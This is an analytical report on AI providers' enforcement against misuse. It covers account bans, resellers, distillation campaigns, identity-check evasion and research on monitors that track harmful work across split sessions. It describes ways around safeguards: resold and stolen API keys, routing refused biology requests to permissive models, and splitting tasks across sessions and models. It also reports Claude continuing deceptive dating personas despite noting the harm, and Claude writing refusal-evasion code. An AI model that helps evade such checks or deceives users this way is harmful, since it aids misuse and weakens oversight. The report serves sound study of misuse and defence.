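Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. The series goes back to the second half of 2024, when it banned 1.1 million accounts (Anthropic, 2025).

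| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures and because Anthropic may receive an appeal in one period and decide it in a later one.

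Anthropic does not explain the jump in 2026. More customers, more fraudulent sign-ups and better detection probably all contributed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the count only in terms of usage policy violations, but by January 2026 its description also covered breaches of its terms of service and supported regions policy. If the count itself became broader, that would explain some of the growth.

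The total does not separate these reasons, so someone who tried to design a missile counts the same as someone who signed up from an unsupported country. It also does not show how many of the accounts used the API.

One organisation can also add thousands. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through large groups of accounts, many of them fraudulent:

| Company | Accounts that Anthropic linked to it |
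|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380, during one ten-day period |
| Alibaba | nearly 5,000 in one of its two main groups |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 |
| Zhipu | 273, during one ten-day period |

If Anthropic banned all the accounts in this table, its count of banned accounts would rise by more than 12,000, but only four customers would lose access. A single account can also serve many customers. One that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so closing it affected them all.

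The total also leaves out misuse that Anthropic missed, and even the successful cases often took a long time. The Yemeni group got as far as a field test, and a hacker used one stolen API key for about three weeks.

Wrongful bans are slightly easier to estimate. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If all bans had been wrong at the same rate that appeals succeeded, 10.6%, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. That is almost certainly too high, because an innocent customer has much more reason to appeal than a reseller with many other accounts. But 42,000 is probably too low, because some innocent customers will not have appealed and Anthropic may have rejected others by mistake.

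The higher success rate of appeals in 2026 could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Either way, it is a good reason not to assume that more bans mean better enforcement.

OpenAI's transparency page gives no overall total for banned accounts. OpenAI publishes figures that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, but these are a poor substitute. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they cover EU activity on ChatGPT and a few related services, but not the API. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so one piece of content can lead to several, and it classes warnings as suspensions of service.

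The figures in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) apply only to certain features of its Claude.ai website. They include action against accounts there but do not cover API enforcement.

No outside body appears to check the ban totals. The reports the EU requires follow a standard template, which makes them easier to read, but the companies fill it in themselves. GAO's auditors could compare the US government's log of arms violations with other records and find gaps in it. Anthropic's bans have had no comparable public audit, so readers have to trust the company on both the number of bans and the reasons for them.

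### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI publishes case studies of some of the people it bans. Readers can learn more about what abusers do from these than from the total number of bans, but they can't learn how common abuse is, because OpenAI chooses which cases to describe.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia against men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote advertisements with ChatGPT and used the API to automate conversations with victims, so investigators who looked at only one of the two products would have missed part of the operation. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

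The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, since a provider may be able to read scammers' reports to their bosses but can't see their bank accounts.

Later reports concern political influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. One group produced social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. The think tank had copied academic work and put false names on it.

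OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* followed in October. It covers the Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. Antoniuk does not say when OpenAI first noticed the accounts, but the Iranian campaign had been running for over a year before the company reported it.

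All these cases ended in bans, but some of the people behind such campaigns have come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video-generation models. OpenAI could close the accounts but had no control over those models.

### Where safeguards have constrained misuse

Providers ban customers after at least some misuse, so bans are weaker evidence of prevention than cases in which someone wanted a model's help and had to accept less.

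In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher was using Claude for work on highly pathogenic avian influenza. The virus kills about half of the people known to have caught it but does not yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher was studying how it adapts to mammals and planned to introduce mutations associated with airborne spread. This work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a dangerous strain.

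The researcher was in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, but connected through a rented server in the United States and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to its biology classifiers, which block such work on its stronger models. It judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies, and much less help than a stronger model could have given.

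The evidence is somewhat indirect. Anthropic does not describe a failed attempt to use a stronger model, so the researcher might have chosen the weak ones because they were cheap or familiar. But after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 rather than a stronger model, which fits Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic also made the estimate of how much Claude helped, and it has an interest in that estimate being low.

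Even by Anthropic's account, the researcher could still use Claude. The classifiers limited the quality of the help, and that limit depended on the less protected models being bad at biology.

The case of Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies accused of distillation, is clearer because Anthropic observed why Zhipu's employees changed course. Zhipu tried to collect answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to improve the hacking skills of its own model, GLM-5.3. Fable had stronger protections against cyber misuse than earlier models, and these made its answers less useful, so Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable.

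Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Fable's safeguards had worked, but Zhipu still got training material from a leading American model.

Something similar may have happened after ChatGPT refused to give a user linked to Chinese law enforcement a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI does not know how much the refusal delayed or weakened the operation.

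Anthropic can protect its older models better or stop offering them, and either step would have hindered both Zhipu and the influenza researcher. It can't do either with a competitor's model. If only one provider strengthens its safeguards, it may protect its own model but send some of its worst customers to another company.

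## Do banned customers get back in?

Some banned customers get back in, and at least one returned within days. A banned customer can open a new account under another name, buy access from a reseller or use a stolen key. These returns are hard to count because the customer looks like somebody new. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans but not how many of the people behind them return.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from cases that Anthropic investigated and published because they were unusual. But outside researchers have studied the resellers, and their findings agree with Anthropic's on several points.

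### The virology platform

The most detailed account is of the platform for life-science researchers that Anthropic found in May 2026 through a blocked grant application about the chikungunya virus. Many of its users were virologists, with ties to both civilian and military institutions.

According to Anthropic, questions from the researchers who used the platform went to Claude through a service with zero data retention. The developers, who used Claude to help build the platform, got access through resellers and accounts with invented identities.

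The operator had access again within days of the ban. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The researchers could also still use Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

The route through partners was probably harder to close. A partner passes on requests from its own customers, so removing the platform would have meant either identifying its requests without any stored conversations to search or cutting off the partner's other customers too.

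The developers also changed what they sent to Claude. They had already built a fallback that passed sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. After the ban, they modified the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models and tested that prohibited requests did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

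Claude presumably received fewer dangerous requests as a result, which is part of what Anthropic wanted. But Anthropic had found the platform through a blocked request, and a platform that avoids blocked requests leaves investigators much less evidence.

The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic does not say how useful the competitor's model was to the researchers, so readers cannot tell whether the ban slowed them down.

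A banned business with customers of its own will spend money on new accounts to get back in. Many banned customers probably have less reason to return. Someone banned over a single piece of malware, for example, may just try another company's model.

### What resellers sell and who buys it

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains that a customer's software sends each request to the reseller's server, which forwards it to Anthropic and passes back the answer. Customers usually pay about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for), 70–90% below Anthropic's own price.

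Much of the demand is ordinary. Qian's list of buyers includes professors, students, hobbyists and technology workers, as well as companies and small sellers who repackage the access for individuals. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. The trade is also poorly hidden. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

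Most resellers depend on other merchants, some of whom open or acquire accounts in bulk while others supply phone numbers or handle payments. When Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, those suppliers stay in business, and Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. The article is based partly on informal conversations and gives no count of such cases, but the virology platform's quick return makes the claim believable.

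The prices are so low that resellers must be saving or earning money somewhere else. Some split a flat-rate subscription among several people or use free credit and discounts. Others use accounts bought with stolen cards, although Qian could not establish what share these make up. A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered.

Resellers may also keep their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. In May, Qian described this as an unverified belief among Chinese developers. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, and that the transcripts came from intermediaries that had logged what their users wrote. This supports the developers' suspicion, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a grievance against SenseTime.

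### How one account can hide a dozen customers

A reseller usually spreads its customers' requests across a pool of accounts. One person's requests can therefore end up in several accounts, mixed with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic investigated an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using it. One of them had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block this, because the proposed work focused on weakening a virus and could be useful for legitimate medicine.

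Suspicious behaviour is harder to see when a reseller puts several customers on one account. If one customer asks about viruses related to smallpox and eleven want help with websites, the account as a whole may look fairly harmless. Closing it cuts off all twelve, but the customer who asked about the viruses can then buy access from another reseller, and Anthropic may never have learned that person's name.

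Qian goes too far in arguing that US companies do not control inference, meaning the running of the model, for people who use a reseller. Anthropic's classifiers can still block a request that reaches Claude, which is why the virology platform needed a fallback. But when a request comes through a reseller, Anthropic can't tell who sent it, so a ban is of little use.

### An audit of 17 resellers

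OpenAI and Google have resellers too. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the published code of academic papers. They began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for other projects that used the same services, which brought the totals to 17 resellers and 187 papers.

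The 23% is one of the few figures on this market with a known denominator. It covers only researchers who published their code and presented at those conferences, so it is weak evidence of how common resold access is among businesses or criminals. Most of the people who wrote the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where some of the models are not officially available.

People who did not disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The study does not establish why. The AI providers may have been responsible, but small businesses with very low prices often fail anyway. Eleven of the 17 ran mainly on freely available software for managing keys and passing on requests. A new reseller therefore doesn't have to write its own, which may be one reason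 replacements appear so quickly.

The researchers tested three of the services in depth. When they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash directly, it correctly answered about 84% of the questions in a medical benchmark, but supposedly the same model scored only about 37% through the resellers. They also tried to identify the models behind 24 of the resellers' offerings by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven offerings failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official version.

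A failed test is evidence, but not proof, that the reseller swapped the model. The results come from three services and may not apply to the other 14. Still, they suggest that some people who pay for a leading model through a reseller get a worse one.

A banned customer who returns through a reseller may get less capable help than before, which could limit misuse. But if the reseller substitutes another company's model, the original provider's safeguards don't apply to it. When Zhang and colleagues rated answers for harmfulness, resold models sometimes scored slightly lower than the official ones and sometimes almost twice as high.

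### Stolen keys

Anthropic reports that resellers often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. The resellers' requests then arrive with a paying customer's valid key. That customer may have been with Anthropic for years, so the usual warning signs of a new account are missing.

Criminals also use stolen keys directly. Anthropic investigated hackers who were probably affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. In several break-ins, they stole their targets' AI keys from the targets' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One hacker also worked on a website, disguised as a French police site, for selling stolen payment cards.

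A stolen API key is easier to deal with than a stolen rifle because the owner or provider can cancel it, which stops it working everywhere, but the theft is harder to notice. A missing rifle leaves a gap in the rack, while a thief can copy a key without removing the original or interrupting the customer's software. The first sign might be an unexpectedly large bill. The hackers were able to attack several organisations in three weeks.

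The customer whose key the hackers used may have done nothing wrong, since the theft took place at a supplier. Closing the customer's account would have stopped the hackers but punished one of their victims. Cancelling only the key would have spared the customer, but hackers who still had access to the supplier's systems might have been able to steal its replacement.

### Identity checks and stand-ins

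Anthropic's identity checks should make re-entry harder, because a new email address costs almost nothing and a new face is more difficult to obtain.

Resellers have adapted to the checks. Qian reports that agents recruit residents of lower-income countries to complete them for accounts that others will use. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that Chinese sellers were offering both synthetic documents and stand-in account holders by November 2026. A stand-in resembles the corrupt official who signs an arms trafficker's end-user certificate, because the identity is genuine but the named person is not the end user.

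The checks also reach only some customers. Qian says in the article's acknowledgements that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without having to verify her identity. A revised policy took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that under it, some people lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude.

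Resellers' prices roughly indicate how well the restrictions work. In May 2026, resold access cost far less than official access. If bans and identity checks had made accounts scarce, it should have cost more, as smuggled goods usually do. The comparison is imperfect because model swapping and the sale of conversations also push prices down, and Anthropic had introduced its identity checks only the month before. But the trade evidently continued after the checks began. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described it as expanding rapidly.

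Stricter checks also affect people who were not trying to deceive anyone about their purpose. In *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans from the Chinese users' side, 袁 (2026) describes someone who had used Claude from mainland China for over a year, against the rules, and expected to be banned for it. The user was eventually banned, but the stated reason was that Anthropic's systems had concluded, wrongly, that the user was under 18.

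### The distillation campaigns

Distillation can take millions of answers. Anthropic does not serve Chinese companies, so those that want to distil Claude need many accounts under other names, which resellers provide.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times. Tom's Hardware reported that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

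All three companies appeared again in September, when Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Approximate daily average |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
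| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages assume that "May to July" means all three months. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

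The number of accounts a company has is a poor guide to how heavily it uses each one. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of Zhipu's operation, which would be about 2,800 per account if they all went through those 273. A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts might notice Zhipu's and miss Moonshot's.

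Moonshot's case also shows that people can use Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of these users was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Neither user had to get around Anthropic's restrictions, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had already done so.

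Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations for training. That seems plausible, since a company that only wanted to make money from resale would have little reason to leave out its own models.

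### Disputes over the accusations

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that on 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce called US allegations of "industrial-scale" distillation groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

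The ministry was responding to an advisory from several US agencies that, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), named six Chinese companies. Anthropic published its own report the next day. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to doing it without permission and through fraudulent accounts. The ministry defended the technique without addressing that objection.

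Alibaba did not reply to a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who said the allegations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to be the dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months after the article.

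Other critics object to Anthropic as the accuser. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to complain about copying, but it has no bearing on whether somebody opened thousands of accounts under false names.

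A more serious objection is that outsiders can't check the claims. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps saying things "that cannot be verified". Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", but it publishes only part of the evidence. Some of that evidence may be strong. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software, and Alibaba used Claude to build internal systems for developing models. Work like this could easily identify the company doing it.

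The figures for Alibaba have also changed. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September total was over 151 million for May to July. The periods overlap by only about five weeks, so both totals can be right if Alibaba's traffic grew or Anthropic later connected more of it with the company. The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. Anthropic put nearly 5,000 in the first pool but gave no figure for the second, which would need about four times as many to bring the total to 25,000.

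Shared accounts make attribution harder still. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so they probably belonged to resellers with several customers. If investigators attributed every request in such an account to Alibaba, they would overstate its share. Qian had already made a related objection in May, arguing that the AI companies were drawing on a much larger reseller market, and that Anthropic and the White House were wrong to treat the resellers' networks as designed by a few of those companies for distillation.

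### Banning whole organisations

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts and then ban all the accounts together. Closing them one by one lets the customer move its work to the remaining accounts. It may also show the customer which behaviour led to a ban, and so what to avoid in future.

Anthropic banned the accounts of employees at the studio behind the Chinese dating apps with thousands of fake personas, as well as a large number of throwaway organisations. If it had banned only the accounts that ran the personas, the employees could still have used Claude to rebuild the service.

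Anthropic says that banning a customer's accounts together is more effective than banning them separately, but it has published no figures that show this. It would need to compare how quickly customers returned after each kind of ban. The number of accounts banned can't replace that comparison, because a customer that returns is counted again with each new ban.

The individual cases are not very encouraging. Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts is a good argument for finding both pools before closing either, but it also shows how little a large ban can achieve when it misses some accounts. The operator of the virology platform came back within days, even though Anthropic had banned all the accounts it associated with the platform and helped dismantle the relay networks, which is about as thorough as such a ban can be.

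Part of the difficulty may be that Anthropic looks for the organisation using the accounts, while the accounts often belong to a reseller. If Anthropic bans only the accounts Alibaba used, the reseller can supply Alibaba with others. If it bans the reseller's whole pool, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi could all lose access at once, along with many students and programmers, but the merchants who supplied the accounts could still sell new ones.

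A provider cannot shut those merchants down. Export controls do little to help it against distillation either. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that current US rules did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

Large bans can be expensive for Anthropic too. It estimated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that customers whose use broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 calculates that these customers paid between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion, based on revenue of about $33 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

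袁 thinks Chinese users accounted for a considerable part of this but has no figure for them. The estimate covers all kinds of violation, so it doesn't separate out resellers. Still, it shows that Anthropic has a financial reason to be slow about closing accounts, much as an arms exporter has a reason to keep selling to a buyer that breaks its promises. Stolen cards are an exception, because the real cardholder can demand the money back. The estimate also excludes revenue from violations Anthropic hasn't noticed, so it may leave out some banned customers who have come back and are paying again.

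## Can a provider tell what its model is being used for?

Arms inspectors can count rifles but can't tell how soldiers used them, a gap GAO found in American monitoring. An AI provider starts with more evidence of use, because customers have to tell the model what they want and often add emails, plans and test results.

However, a customer only has to describe the task, and the same task can serve very different purposes. In several cases from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the requests looked fairly ordinary, so Anthropic had to work out the purpose from other material, and it did not always succeed.

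### Purchase requests from Moscow

A customer who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchase requests. The items included German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The customer said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work.

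The emails described the buyer as someone in foreign outreach at an unnamed research organisation. Asking a supplier for a quote is routine office work, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request seemed mundane by itself.

But the customer also used Claude to write briefings for a director. The briefings acknowledged that European trade controls blocked direct supply and explained how to get around them by sending the goods through a third country. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the account, but the briefings are the clearest evidence in the case of the customer's purpose. Anthropic banned the account for breaking both its usage policy and its regional rules.

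A German manufacturer that received one of the emails would have known only about the vaguely described research organisation. Anthropic could compare the email with the customer's briefings to the boss because the customer had used Claude to write both. If the customer had written the briefings without Claude, Anthropic would have had little more than some requests for quotes and a suspicious delivery address. Even with the briefings, it could not confirm whether some of the orders were for the Russian government or defence industry.

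### Toxin research with a medical aim

Biology is harder because much of it is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm people. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines.

One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins from several groups of animals, and then a system for optimising their properties. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. Some of these molecules came from toxins whose export many governments control because they could be used to incapacitate people.

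A second researcher, also working in a largely medical context, redesigned toxins by computer. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of these two vague.

Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, whereas these users were experienced scientists working on new compounds.

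Anthropic was worried mainly about the setting. Both researchers revealed to Claude that their work belonged to state-supported programmes, and international bodies had raised concerns about toxin research in the first researcher's location. The vague progress reports are weaker evidence, since scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors.

None of this established that either researcher wanted to hurt anyone, and Anthropic does not claim that they did. It banned them for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it never had to decide what the toxins were for. If the researchers had worked in a supported country, Anthropic would have faced a much harder decision.

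### Conversations on the dating apps

The Chinese studio that ran thousands of fake dating profiles gave Claude instructions similar to those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, including never to reveal that the profiles were automated. That instruction would be unremarkable in an app whose users knew they were talking to a machine, but the studio advertised its service as fully human.

Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks and stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but still answered in character. Anthropic concluded that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

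The studio's software was much more revealing. It generated fake likes and visitors, and kept track of users who were starting to doubt that their matches were human. The developers' documentation described a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, which made the fake profiles more believable.

Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it worked this out, but it helped that the studio had used Claude both to build the apps and to run the profiles. A provider whose model was used only for the conversations would have seen millions of flirtatious messages and had no obvious reason to object to them.

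### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Some customers deliberately make their requests look harmless by dividing up the work. An Iranian customer building malware and fake login pages presented the project as a series of ordinary web development jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the customer broke the work into smaller sessions. The Yemeni missile group also split its work so that no single session revealed its whole aim.

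A customer can also divide a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weak one. When the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded about 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the task. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude.

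In those experiments Claude contributed ordinary, secure code. Its provider could not have prevented the misuse by blocking harmful answers more reliably, because Claude had not given any.

A provider has to consider separate conversations together, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues. One of its examples is a person who gets a remote job under a false identity. A request for a cover letter or for help with an interview question is harmless by itself.

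In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting up the work helps a user complete a harmful project. They tried two such projects on nine models. The average success rate was 18.7% when they used a single prompt, 26% when they spread the work over one conversation, and 37.4% when they split it across separate sessions. Splitting the work made little difference with a couple of the models.

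Isak and Dressman then tested ways to detect the split projects. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of them. Their own system caught 75%. It compares what the model has produced for each user with lists of the components a harmful project needs, and keeps a running total across sessions.

This approach largely avoids the question of purpose. A customer can invent a good reason for wanting a fake login page, but the page still counts towards the total. However, experts have to write the lists in advance, so the system can miss a project that nobody anticipated. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each customer would use only one account.

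Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and sends the most suspicious groups to a language model for review. They hid split-up hacking campaigns in simulated traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate.

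The new monitor caught 81–87% of campaigns when there were only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, at a somewhat higher false-alarm rate. Its lead over ordinary monitoring shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say their method helps but does not solve the problem.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time, because a provider can still ban a user after a late alarm but can't recover data that has already been stolen. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. On split tasks, the best type of monitor gave a harmful transcript a higher score than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm after the model had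 started doing something harmful and before it had finished the job.

None of these monitors would catch a customer who spreads the work across several companies, unless the companies shared what they knew. For instance, a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software also connected the software to a model on an internal network, where no outside provider could examine the requests.

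### What providers cannot see

Monitoring across conversations requires someone to store them, and zero data retention prevents that. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. The monitor in Isak and Dressman's test worked in roughly the same way, and it missed more than half of the split projects.

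Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions could point to a cyberattack.

Customers have good reasons to want their data deleted, though. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which may be subject to strict rules about who can read them. A law firm that insists on zero data retention, for example, is probably protecting its clients rather than hiding a weapons project. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to update its contracts and notify its own customers.

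Anthropic nevertheless decided to keep data from its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period, effective 9 June 2026, that also covers customers who reach the models through cloud companies. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each instance.

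Anthropic expected its data retention requirement to be unpopular. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from it after pushback from businesses.

Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the conversations in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review them. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

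This should work well when a bank wants to catch a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen one of its API keys. It is less useful when the customer itself is misusing Claude, because the customer would receive the warning. The US military accepted a similar weakness when it let Ukrainian forces count their own missiles. Much therefore depends on which customers Anthropic accepts, and the virology platform had managed to use zero data retention.

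OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the provider slightly more information. According to Axios, it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cautioned in August that outsiders could not yet check whether the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations.

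A provider may also be unable to see how its model is used when customers reach it through a cloud company. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that before Fable 5, the prompts and answers of customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service stayed inside Amazon's systems. Customers initially had to share them with Anthropic to use Fable 5. AWS's *Data retention* now lists that arrangement as a legacy option. It also describes a mode in which Amazon's staff review conversations and the model's developer does not see them.

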